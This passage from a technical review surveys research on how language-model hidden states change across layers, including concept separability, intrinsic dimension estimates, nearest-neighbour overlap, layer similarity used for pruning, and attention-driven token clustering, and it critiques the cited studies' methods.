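When Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the vectors of the last six tokens, the score for syntax twins was above 0.7 at every depth. When they averaged the vectors instead, which discards word order, the score was lower but still above 0.4. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Averaging raised their score, probably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order.

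To check what these scores measured, they built group averages. A syntax average S combines sentences with the same grammatical template, so that their different meanings roughly cancel out. A meaning average combines translations of one sentence into six languages. They removed each sentence's component along the relevant average:

x → x − (x · S / ‖S‖²) S

Removing the syntax average lowered the score for syntax twins, and removing the meaning average lowered the score for paraphrases, mainly in the middle layers. Removing averages taken from unrelated sentences generally lowered the scores less. But in the middle layers, removing an unrelated syntax average from the joined vectors also had a strong effect, which Acevedo and colleagues don't explain.

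Meaning and syntax are only partly separate. Removing meaning left the syntax score largely intact, but removing syntax lowered the paraphrase score, because a sentence's position among other sentences became less like its paraphrase's position. Removing syntax still made it easier to match a sentence with its own paraphrase in a retrieval test. The correct paraphrase was among the three with the highest cosine similarity for 85% of sentences before any removal, 90% after removing the syntax average, and 66% after removing the meaning average. Each percentage is the best result from any layer, so these results don't show where the effects occur.

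The early syntax result doesn't show that the network has analysed grammar by that depth. Much about a word's part of speech can be inferred from the word alone, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that much of this information survives a pass through random layers. With six tokens side by side, a network could therefore score well on syntax twins before analysing any grammar. Paraphrases use different words in a different order, so this information helps much less with them. Meaning appeared earlier in Gemma 3 12B than in DeepSeek-V3, though in Gemma a dip followed.

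### Different concepts, tokens and yardsticks

Even with the same model and type of probe, scores vary across layers differently for each concept. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the score for truthfulness was highest in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, while the scores for toxicity and sentiment rose in later layers. These scores are relative to layer 0, so a negative score means that the probe did worse than at layer 0, not that it did worse than chance. The score for reasoning was negative between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* suggests that the model is combining several facts at those layers, but a dip in a probe's score doesn't test this explanation.

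The separation at the latest layer was found in hidden states taken after the model had written an answer. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B on the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. For each problem, it sampled 512 responses, grouped them by type of solution and compared their hidden states. It chose layer 32 of 36, where the groups were far apart and had a high silhouette score. This score compares an item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group.

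Distances between groups can grow just because residual stream vectors get longer with depth. The silhouette score avoids this problem because multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change it. But the groups may also separate because different solutions consist of different text, which the model has already written by the time it reaches the answer. The result is therefore useful for choosing a layer from which to tell solutions apart, but it provides little evidence about when the model selected one.

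Most tokens that belong to a concept may not become separable at any layer. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, scored tokens and image patches by their dot product with a concept's direction. On one image collection, they measured the proportion of patches showing a concept that scored higher than 98% of patches from images without it. This proportion grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, but its highest average was only about 0.4.

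The few tokens with very high scores were much more reliable than the rest. For Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Goldberg and colleagues compared several methods for detecting whether a concept was present, and used separate validation data to choose the best layer for each method and concept. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Data | Highest-scoring token | Average of all tokens | Last token |
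|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Emotions in text (GoEmotions) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Each method was already using its best layer, so changing the layer would not have closed these gaps. A graph of last-token or averaged states could therefore fail to show a concept that is easy to detect elsewhere in the same input.

In *MindCraft*, Tian, He and colleagues (2025) identify a "branching layer" for each pair of concepts and use these layers to build concept trees. They change one word of a prompt, for example turning a "powerful" leader into a "powerless" one, and compare the final token's value vectors from the two prompts at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A token's value vector is the information that attention can pass on from it. To compare the two vectors, they express them in the main directions of the layer's value matrix, keep the ten largest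 components of each and calculate their cosine similarity. The branching layer is the first one where the similarity falls below 0.9.

In the leader prompt, the similarity stayed high until about layer 10 and then dropped sharply. In a medical prompt, changing the drug or disease led to earlier branching than changing the month. When Tian and colleagues added a statement that the year was extremely important, 2024 and 2025 branched earlier than they had without it. The distance between the words' input embeddings didn't reliably predict the branching layer (correlation −0.22, p = 0.26), so the trees don't simply reproduce those distances.

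The fixed cutoff is a problem, however, because the typical similarity between unrelated vectors changes with depth. A branching layer does not show that two concepts are separable in the usual sense either. It is identified by comparing only two vectors, without other examples of either concept to show how much variation is normal. Replacing "powerful" with "mighty" might also push the cosine similarity below 0.9, so synonym swaps would provide a useful baseline for each layer.

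Concepts can also look inseparable when compared at a single layer. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) averaged each sentence's token vectors at the final layers of BERT-large and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They divided the cosine distance between two classes by the average distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation by this measure.

| Pair of concepts | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
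|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues interpret these results as showing that separation falls gradually as distinctions become harder for people to make. But BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly better than it separated computer science from Shakespeare. The academic sentences came from Wikipedia and academic collections, while all the tweets came from one collection about the 2020 US election. Using one collection makes the hate-speech comparison fairer, but the large drop in separation may partly reflect the lack of differences in style and source.

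A ratio of 1.012 doesn't rule out a good linear boundary, because a few informative coordinates barely affect a distance computed over thousands of them. Ponde and colleagues found a difference in how the two kinds of tweets spread around their averages in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025), but not in BERT (p = 0.13). They measured only the final layer, so hate speech might be more separable at an earlier one.

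### Is there a single separation layer?

Comparing these studies with one another is difficult because they differ in several ways at once. Comparisons within a study are more informative, since they keep most things the same:

| What changes | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Exam subjects and answer letters in Llama 3 70B with examples | Subjects clearest at layer 7, answers between layers 40 and 77 | Doimo and colleagues |
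| Token position | Masked and visible words in BERT | Capacity for words rises with depth at masked positions and falls at visible ones | *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* |
| Prompt | No examples and five examples in Llama 3 8B | Broad plateau until layer 13 without examples, sharp peak near layer 3 with five | Doimo and colleagues |
| Criterion | Well-trained probe and manifold capacity for parts of speech at visible positions in BERT | Probe accuracy rises with depth, capacity falls | *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* |

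Comparing subjects and answers rules out a single separation layer for a whole model. With the same prompts, tokens and clustering method, the clusters match subject labels best at one end of the network and answer labels best at the other.

A single concept could still have its own separation layer if the researcher fixed the prompt, token and criterion. Some image networks come close to having such layers. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, the convolutional network ResNet152 forms separate density peaks for animals and objects at layer 97 and for individual classes around layer 140. In a Vision Transformer trained on the same images, the peaks develop more gradually, starting in the middle of the network.

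In language models, separability often levels off instead of peaking, so a range of layers describes it better than a single layer does. It leveled off in the classification tasks of Yang and colleagues, and the paraphrase score in DeepSeek-V3 stayed high from the central layers almost to the end.

The order in which distinctions appear is more consistent than the layer numbers at which they appear. Distinctions that are obvious from the input, such as parts of speech or the subject of a prompt full of examples, tend to appear early. Shared meaning across different wordings and alignment with the words the model is about to produce appear later.

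## How does the pattern of neighbours change with depth?

An item usually keeps most of its nearest neighbours from one transformer layer to the next. Some overlap is inevitable, because a block only adds its output to the residual stream. Researchers need to know how much overlap this addition would produce by itself before they interpret how neighbours change with depth.

### The overlap that addition guarantees

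One way to find out is to replace a block's output with a random vector of equal length for each item, add it to the stream, and count how many neighbours survive. If uᵢ is the random vector for item i, the squared distance between items i and j becomes

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² + 2(xᵢ − xⱼ) · (uᵢ − uⱼ)

Suppose the items are 10 apart, the random vectors have length 2, and the stream has 4,096 coordinates. The second term is then close to 2² + 2² = 8 for every pair, so it hardly affects the ranking. The third term averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Squared distances rise from about 100 to about 108. Two neighbours are likely to swap places only if their distances from the item differ by roughly half a percent or less.

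Random vectors of this size barely disturb neighbourhoods, so an overlap of 0.9 between adjacent layers may mean that the block rearranged the items much more than chance would. But this comparison can exaggerate the block's effect, because real outputs tend to concentrate in a few directions. If the outputs and the differences between items all lay in the same 20 directions, the third term would vary about 14 times as much. A fairer control would draw random vectors with the same covariance as the real outputs, or swap the real outputs between items.

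The control also has to be repeated at every depth. If the items spread apart faster than the outputs grow, overlap will rise towards 1 even if the later blocks' computations are no less important than those of earlier blocks.

### Expansion followed by compression

In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues tracked neighbours through transformers that model proteins (ESM-2) and images (iGPT). They averaged the token vectors of each protein or image, estimated the intrinsic dimension at every block, and measured the neighbourhood overlap between consecutive blocks. The largest models of each kind gave these results:

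| | ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | iGPT, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated dimension | about 32 | 32 |
| Estimated dimension after the peak | 5 to 7 | about 22 |
| Neighbours kept per block, early layers | about 50% | about 70% |
| Neighbours kept per block, middle layers | over 90% | about 90% |
| Highest label overlap | about 0.8 | 0.35 |

The dimension peaked in roughly the first third of each network and then fell. Neighbours changed quickly during the peak, slowly after it, and quickly again near the output. Label overlap was highest in the compressed region. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group with a common ancestor and similar structure, and the overlap score excluded close relatives from the same family. This score rose from almost zero at the input to about 0.8 in the middle, then fell to 0.4 at the last hidden layer.

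Valeriani and colleagues compare this sequence to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The models had learned to fill in missing amino acids or predict the next pixel, so their last layers have to return to such details. In iGPT, the pattern developed during training. The dimension was flat across the layers before training, then the early peak appeared, and the compression in the layers after it developed later.

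The 90% overlap in the middle layers might be no higher than the residual baseline, the overlap that random outputs of the same length would give. The 50% overlap in the early protein layers is harder to explain by addition alone, unless the outputs there are several times longer than the distances between proteins. They could be that long near the input, where the stream contains little besides the embedding.

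Researchers can use the dimension curve to help choose a layer for finding related items. This doesn't require labels or depend on the baseline. In another protein model, searching for related proteins in a layer from the compressed region instead of the last layer improved accuracy by about 6%.

Valeriani and colleagues had only preliminary results for language. In Llama 2 70B, the dimension had three peaks and two dips across the layers. Label overlap for the sentiment of film reviews was highest at the first dip, about 30% of the way through.

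### Does the peak mark an abstraction phase?

Later work interprets the peak in dimension as the place where the model turns words into more abstract content. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025) describe a "high-dimensional abstraction phase" in language models. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that dimension peaks in the early to middle layers, and that linear probes then become better at reading high-level meaning.

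Haim and McNamee's own experiments show that the shape of the curve depends on which tokens one compares. They took 1,000 short and 1,000 long Wikipedia passages, all ending in a full stop, and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured dimension with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The ratio is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally and 1 if a single direction holds all of it.

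The dimension for the final full stops, which differ only in their context, rose and fell in the early layers and then stayed fairly stable. The tokens fourth from the end, which differ from passage to passage, had broader dimension curves, often with several peaks. A dimension peak at a particular layer therefore partly depends on the choice of token.

Two controls suggest that the curves reflect something the models learned. Passages tended to give higher dimensions in their original order than with their words shuffled, and untrained models produced differently shaped curves. Neither control shows that the additional dimensions contain abstract content.

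Haim and McNamee also compared angles between the hidden states of tokens fourth from the end. In the early layers, the angle between two hidden states was unrelated to how much the model's predictions at those tokens differed, but in roughly the last third of the layers, smaller angles went with more similar predictions. Euclidean distance had no stable relationship with prediction similarity at any depth, because differences in vector length obscured it. A late-layer graph built from cosine similarity may therefore group tokens by the model's next-token predictions, while a Euclidean graph of the same tokens may not.

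### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rising part of these curves can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension at all. Almost every operation in a neural network is Lipschitz, which means that it can't stretch distances by more than some fixed factor L:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

Dimension here measures how quickly the share of the data within distance r of a point shrinks as r approaches 0. If the share shrinks like r², for example, the dimension is 2. A Lipschitz layer stretches distances by at most a constant factor L, so every point within r of x ends up within Lr of x's new position. The ball of radius Lr around that position therefore contains at least as much of the data as the original ball of radius r did. A constant factor doesn't affect the exponent as r approaches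 0, so the dimension can stay the same or fall but can't rise, which means a network of such layers can bend or fold a line but can't turn it into a filled square.

Standard self-attention is an exception, because it is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. In transformers that normalise the hidden states before each attention layer, this hardly weakens the argument, because normalisation bounds the inputs.

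A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the possible prompts of finite length form a countable set, as do the hidden states they produce. A countable set has dimension 0, so the true intrinsic dimension is 0 at every layer, regardless of what estimators return.

Schulte and Rügamer used 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and three language models to investigate what affects the estimates. The estimates depend on ratios between the distances to nearer and farther neighbours. In the early layers, all these distances grew by similar amounts, which moved the ratios closer to 1 and raised the estimates. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell.

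If every item's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the estimated dimension is 1/ln(11/10), or about 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to about 20.5, but doubling them leaves it unchanged. Hidden states do get longer with depth, as Schulte and Rügamer also found, but lengthening them all by the same factor wouldn't change the estimate, so it can't explain the curve.

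Adding random vectors can raise the estimate too. Independent vectors of length 10 add about 200 to every squared distance, so distances of 10 and 11 become about 17.3 and 17.9, and the estimate rises to about 30. The random-vector control would therefore help show how much of the early rise is specific to what the blocks compute.

Schulte and Rügamer ruled out two other explanations. The number of coordinates was the same at every layer, and the average cosine similarity between prompts stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia across layers. The best match they found was the entropy of the variance, which is higher when the variance is spread more evenly across directions. Its curve over the layers closely resembled the dimension curve in both vision and language models. They suggest reading dimension estimates as a sign of how widely the variance is spread across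 linear directions.

The two quantities can differ despite the resemblance. A curve that winds through 50 directions has high entropy but only one dimension. The participation ratio that Haim and McNamee used also measures linear spread, so it can rise without contradicting the theorem, for example when a line is bent.

The estimates are still useful despite the theorem, because it concerns infinitely small distances, whereas the estimators use the distances between actual data points. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a ribbon one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, neighbouring points are about a millimetre apart, so the estimated dimension is close to 1. If a layer stretches the ribbon to a width of one metre, the estimate will be close to 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, but the higher estimate reflects a real change in shape.

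Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator of dimension should at least never give a higher estimate at a later layer of a Lipschitz network. That is a reasonable requirement for estimating the true dimension. But for a language model, a perfect estimate of the true dimension would be 0 at every layer, and researchers would learn nothing from it about how the prompts are arranged. Density-peak clustering, for instance, needs a finite-scale estimate to calculate densities.

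The objection therefore does not affect the neighbour changes and label overlaps that Valeriani and colleagues measured, but it does undermine the inference that the data came to occupy a higher-dimensional surface because the estimate rose. Calling the peak an abstraction phase requires separate evidence about content, such as label overlap.

### Loops that last

Zigzag persistence tracks each loop in the neighbour graph from the layer where it appears to the layer where it disappears, so it can show whether the same structure lasts for many layers. Gardinazzi and colleagues applied it to the final tokens of prompts in four 32-layer models. The prompts came from film reviews, general web text, mathematics problems and code.

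The network can be divided into four phases. In the early layers, many loops form and soon vanish, so the prompts are changing neighbours quickly. Loops from the middle layers tend to last longest. A few short-lived adjustments follow, while many of the middle-layer loops survive. In the last two or three layers, many new loops appear and old ones break up. The pattern was similar across models and types of text.

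One of the measures behind this account favours the middle layers because of how it is calculated. Gardinazzi and colleagues take the share of a layer's loops that persist to each other layer, then average these shares, weighting each by the squared distance between the two layers to emphasise long-lived loops. A middle layer is at most about 16 layers from any other, while the first layer is up to 31 away. If 10% of loops disappeared at every step throughout the network, the weighted average would still peak in the middle, with about 0.30 at layer 16 and 0.11 at layer 1.

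The raw counts are better evidence. In Llama 3 8B, loops born in the second half of the network were more likely to be long-lived than those born in the first half, even though they had fewer layers left. But this could be because later outputs are smaller relative to the distances between prompts, and Gardinazzi and colleagues don't compare the lifetimes with those from random outputs.

One test of the four phases was to remove five consecutive blocks at a time and measure accuracy on Winogrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark. Removing early blocks reduced accuracy almost to chance, removing later-middle blocks had little effect, and removing the last blocks reduced accuracy again. These results fit the four phases, but they would also fit simpler accounts in which the later-middle blocks just make small changes.

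Using the loops to choose which layers to delete worked about as well as using existing measures based on cosine similarity. With equal numbers of layers removed, Mistral 7B answered 53.2% of exam questions correctly under the loop criterion and 38.2% under the cosine measures. Llama 2 did better under the cosine measures, with 44.0% compared to 37.4% under the loop criterion. For Llama 3, the methods gave the same accuracy.

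### Trees within a text

The graphs so far connect different prompts or proteins. *StructLens* instead links each token of one text to the most similar token before it, forming a tree. Sakajo and colleagues measured how often tokens that are close in this tree are also close in the text. They computed the share of connected four-token groups in the tree whose tokens are consecutive in the text. If each token links to the one just before it, the share is 1. If six later tokens all link to the first token, the share is 1 in 20.

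In Llama 3.1 8B, this share rose from the first layers to about the middle of the network and then fell. Shuffling the tokens reduced it, so it depends on normal word order and not just on tokens at neighbouring positions having similar vectors. In checkpoints of another model, OLMo 2 7B, groups of three became common earlier in training than groups of five. Sakajo and colleagues compare these groups to the chunks of words that linguists study, but they didn't check whether the groups match those chunks.

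They also compared the trees of different layers by counting the links that changed. The layers fell into three or four "islands", runs of neighbouring layers with similar trees. The divisions between islands were consistent across texts. This is more informative than the islands themselves, because a clustering algorithm would split even a steady drift into consecutive runs, but nothing in a steady drift would make it split at the same places each time.

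The trees had mixed success as a guide to pruning. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, pruning with the standard cosine measure removed layers 24 to 27, while pruning with the link-counting measure removed layers 23 to 26. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 43.0% with the cosine measure and 57.1% with the link-counting measure, compared with 70.4% for the full model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the link-counting measure did worse than cosine on average across six tasks.

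### A length problem in multilingual trees

Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, used the trees to compare languages. They ran 997 sentences and their translations through several models and computed the tree edit distance. This is the number of node insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence.

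In two multilingual models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the trees for German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were fairly close to the English ones. The trees for three languages with little training data, Aranese (spoken in the Pyrenees), Guarani (in Paraguay) and Jinghpaw (in Myanmar), were further away. Cosine similarity between averaged vectors hardly differed between the two groups, staying near 0.9 for all languages in the middle layers. In Olmo 3 7B, a mainly English model, the trees for all the languages were about equally far from the English ones. Sakajo and colleagues conclude that the structure depends on how well a model has learned a language.

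Sentence length may explain much of this. Each insertion or deletion changes the number of nodes by one, so the distance can't be smaller than the difference in length. Dividing by the longer length doesn't remove this floor. The average lengths they report imply the following minimum distances from English, whose sentences average 27 tokens in Gemma and 26 in Olmo:

| Language | Tokens in Gemma 3 4B | Minimum distance | Tokens in Olmo 3 7B | Minimum distance |
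|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 29 | 0.08 | 49 | 0.47 |
| Indonesian | 31 | 0.12 | 40 | 0.36 |
| Japanese | 32 | 0.17 | 59 | 0.56 |
| German | 35 | 0.23 | 41 | 0.36 |
| Aranese | 46 | 0.41 | 49 | 0.47 |
| Guarani | 51 | 0.47 | 56 | 0.54 |
| Jinghpaw | 55 | 0.51 | 60 | 0.57 |

For Gemma, the minimums alone separate the three low-resource languages from the rest. They also put Aranese closest to English and Jinghpaw furthest away, the same order Sakajo and colleagues found. For Olmo, the gap between the two groups disappears, as it did in their results. A tokenizer splits text in unfamiliar languages into more tokens, so length is related to familiarity, but length reflects the tokenizer and not the hidden states. Comparing the trees with random trees of the same lengths would show whether any difference remains.

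### The same sequence in different models

Comparisons between models avoid the residual problem, because one model's blocks don't add to another model's residual stream. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared every layer of each of 24 models with every layer of the others. For each of 2,048 web texts, they took the hidden state of the final token and found its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.

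For one text, about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had seven of ten neighbours in common, whereas unrelated layers would share about 0.05 neighbours on average. Twenty layers later, the text's neighbours had changed in both models. None of its ten neighbours at layer 30 of Llama were the same as at layer 10, but six of them were also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma.

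Layers from different models were generally most similar at proportional depths, so a layer 30% of the way through one model best matched a layer about 30% of the way through another. The match was not strictly proportional for models of very different depth. The early layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, corresponded almost one to one with those of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, while its middle layers matched a much shorter stretch of Mistral's layers. Models were about as similar in their middle layers as at either end.

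For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar than other pairs of layers. A simple significance test would exaggerate the evidence, because nearby layers of one model resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein therefore resampled the table of similarities in blocks of five by five layers, which preserves this local resemblance but scrambles the correspondence in depth. The p-value was still below 0.005 for every pair of models.

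Independently trained models go through similar neighbour changes in the same order, so the changes are not arbitrary. But models can share neighbours for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Many of the ice-climbing text's neighbours in early layers were about unrelated subjects and ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Final-token states are sensitive to such endings, so two models can easily have the same neighbours because of them. Wolfram and Schein found no such surface feature behind the neighbours in later layers, though they acknowledge there may be one.

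The shared sequence also depends on the texts. The correspondence was much weaker when one model processed English books and the other processed German translations of them, and the middle layers were the most similar. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers differed on instructions.

### Graphs whose nodes are layers

A table of similarities between layers is a graph with layers as nodes. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, built such graphs for 13 language models to decide which layers to remove. They counted the pairs of layers with a CKA similarity of at least 0.8. In every model, far more of these pairs were non-adjacent than adjacent. They conclude that redundancy isn't local and that methods that merge only neighbouring layers miss most of it.

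The ratios look less striking given how many pairs of each kind are possible. A model with 28 layers has 27 pairs of adjacent layers and 351 pairs of non-adjacent ones.

| Model | Adjacent pairs scoring at least 0.8 | Non-adjacent pairs scoring at least 0.8 | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 | 4.8 |
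| Qwen3-4B | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 | 3.6 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 96% of adjacent pairs are highly similar, but only 36% of non-adjacent pairs are, so similarity is concentrated among neighbours. In Gemma-2-2B, every pair passes the threshold, so the ratio of 12 is just the number of non-adjacent pairs divided by the number of adjacent pairs.

The threshold may also be too low. With Usama and Jung's 512 texts and Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 coordinates, the width effect alone would give unrelated random vectors an average CKA of about 0.88. The baseline for real hidden states is probably lower, since most non-adjacent pairs in this model score below 0.8, but showing which of the other scores exceed it would require a permutation test.

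Surprisingly, in Qwen2.5-7B, layers 0 to 2 and layers 19 to 27 belong to the same community, although layers 3 to 18 lie between them. Usama and Jung call such layers functionally equivalent, but CKA compares the layers' outputs, not the changes the layers make. A late layer could restore an arrangement that the middle layers had altered, and its output would then resemble an early layer's output even though the two layers make quite different changes.

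Their compression method groups the layers into communities, one for each layer the smaller model will have, and keeps the layer in each community that changes its input most. A short round of further training then recovers some of the lost performance. When they removed half the layers, the compressed model predicted text better than one made with ShortGPT, which scores layers individually, for 12 of the 13 models tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, grouping by communities also did 41% better than dividing the layers into consecutive segments, which is the most direct evidence that grouping non-adjacent layers is useful.

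This success doesn't confirm the CKA analysis, because for nine of the 13 models the method grouped layers by cosine similarity instead. The results also depended on which layer was kept. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the layer that changes its input most gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its community gave 450. If the layers in a community did the same thing, the choice should have mattered much less.

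## What do attention and MLP layers each do to the geometry?

Attention layers mix information between positions and MLP layers don't, so the two can change a similarity graph in different ways. We can work out much of what each can and can't do from simple examples.

### Mixing positions

One attention head adds this vector at position i:

Attn(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, xⱼ is the normalised hidden state at j, and W is a learned matrix. The weights are positive and sum to 1. A layer has many heads, each with its own weights and W, and adds up their outputs.

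Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each adds half of the other's vector to its own. The vectors become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has a squared length of 1.25, so their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8. The distance between them halves, from 1.41 to 0.71.

Mixing can also push tokens apart, because W can reverse a vector even though the attention weights are positive. If tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have half of the other subtracted, they become (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and their cosine falls from 0 to −0.8.

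Attention can also separate identical vectors. Two occurrences of "bank" start from the same embedding, but attention can add a vector from "river" to one and a vector from "savings" to the other.

### Changing each position alone

An MLP layer applies the same function at every position, so two occurrences of "bank" that have the same hidden state before the layer also have the same hidden state after it.

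What an MLP can do is separate classes that no flat boundary divides. Take three items at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, where the middle one belongs to a different class. No single cut puts 0 on one side and both −1 and 1 on the other. But two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If the MLP writes this value into an unused second coordinate, the items move to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a horizontal line at 0.5 separates the classes.

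A nearest-neighbour graph wouldn't show this improvement, because the outer items are 2 apart and only 1.41 from the middle one, which remains the nearest neighbour of both. For the outer items to become each other's nearest neighbours, the MLP would have to write at least 1.74 times the absolute value. If it wrote |x| into the original coordinate instead, the items at −1 and 0 would both end up at 0. No later MLP could separate them, although attention could.

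Small transformers trained on random walks show the two operations working in sequence. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a walker on a square grid makes 20 moves and must finish at a set point. The network sees up to eight moves and predicts the next one. Averaging the moves so far gives the walker's position divided by the number of moves. For instance, two moves right and one move up average to (2/3, 1/3), which is the position (2, 1) divided by 3. Attention can compute such an average by giving every move equal weight.

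Linear probes recovered these averages from the residual stream just after attention. The arrangement was nearly the same (0.95 to 0.97 on a version of CKA) whether the walk had one possible endpoint, two endpoints or obstacles. The similarity dropped sharply after the MLP because each version of the task requires different predictions from the same position. Recurrent networks, which read moves one at a time, predicted equally well without a separate stage for position, so the two stages come from the transformer's architecture as well as from the task.

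### Repeated mixing and token clusters

If mixing makes tokens more alike, many rounds of it might make them identical. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* by treating tokens as particles that attract one another. Assuming that every layer has the same weights, they proved that tokens gather around limiting shapes whose type depends on the value matrix, which is part of W.

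Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys the theory that followed. It usually sets the learned matrices to the identity, leaves out the MLPs and treats depth as continuous time. Normalisation keeps every token on a sphere of radius 1. Each token then moves along the sphere towards a weighted average of all tokens, with weights proportional to

exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)

where β determines how strongly a token favours others that are already similar. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement eventually collapses to a single point. The proof treats the motion as a climb towards greater total similarity. Other arrangements can be balanced, but they are unstable, like a ball on a ridge.

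The collapse can take a very long time. For two tokens separated by an angle θ, the equations imply that the angle shrinks at the rate

2 sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ)))

With β = 5, the angle between tokens 10° apart initially shrinks at a rate of about 96% per unit of time, while the angle between perpendicular tokens initially shrinks at less than 1%. Similar tokens therefore merge quickly into groups, which then merge slowly with each other. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) describes these two stages. A network with a limited number of layers might reach only the first.

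*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) extends the result to GPT-style attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. There too, several clusters can persist for a long time before they merge.

Rigollet supports the theory with measurements from ALBERT XLarge, which suits the theory because all its layers share the same weights. Cosine similarities between tokens moved towards 1 across layers 0, 5, 30 and 48. But the model normally has 24 layers, so the measurements at layers 30 and 48 come from running it for more layers than it was trained with.

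### Do tokens collapse in trained models?

*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reviews tests on GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B with 100 prompts of 200 randomly chosen tokens. Over repeated passes, the distance from the other tokens to the first one shrank to zero, both with attention alone and with the full model. In one example, every token decoded to "The" after four passes. Models normally make a single pass, and ordinary text isn't a random list of tokens, so these tests show where repeated passes lead rather than what happens in normal use.

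A blog post, *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, comes closer to normal use. It measures the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9 in ordinary passages:

| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, at its normal 12 layers | about 0 | 1.0 by layer 3 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, at up to 48 layers | below 0.30 | – |
| GPT-2 small | about 0.87 to 0.97 | – |
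| GPT-2 Large | about 0.16 or less | about 0.75 |

The comparisons between trained and untrained networks are the most informative, because the architecture is the same in each pair. They suggest that training counteracts the architecture's tendency to make tokens alike. The high values for GPT-2 small are harder to interpret. Parupudi found that even unrelated sentences have an average cosine near 1 in that model, so tokens can pass the 0.9 cutoff without having merged.

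The same caution applies to GPT-2 Medium. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found a group of tokens in this model that all had a cosine similarity of 1 with each other. The paper calls this rank collapse "partial" because other tokens stayed distinct. A version of the model with modified attention had no such group.

Merging depends on the weights, so the weights can prevent it. In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) found that similarity doesn't inevitably grow, even in existing pretrained models, and linked its growth to the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights.

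Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, worked out how the effect of a single attention step differs between tokens that attend only to themselves and tokens that attend equally to every token so far. Their result is simplest when W just multiplies vectors by a number w. Suppose the existing hidden state is β times its normalised copy (this β is unrelated to the one above). Spreading attention more evenly then makes tokens more similar if w is positive, and less similar if w is between −β and 0. Without the residual connection, β is 0, so the second case can't occur.

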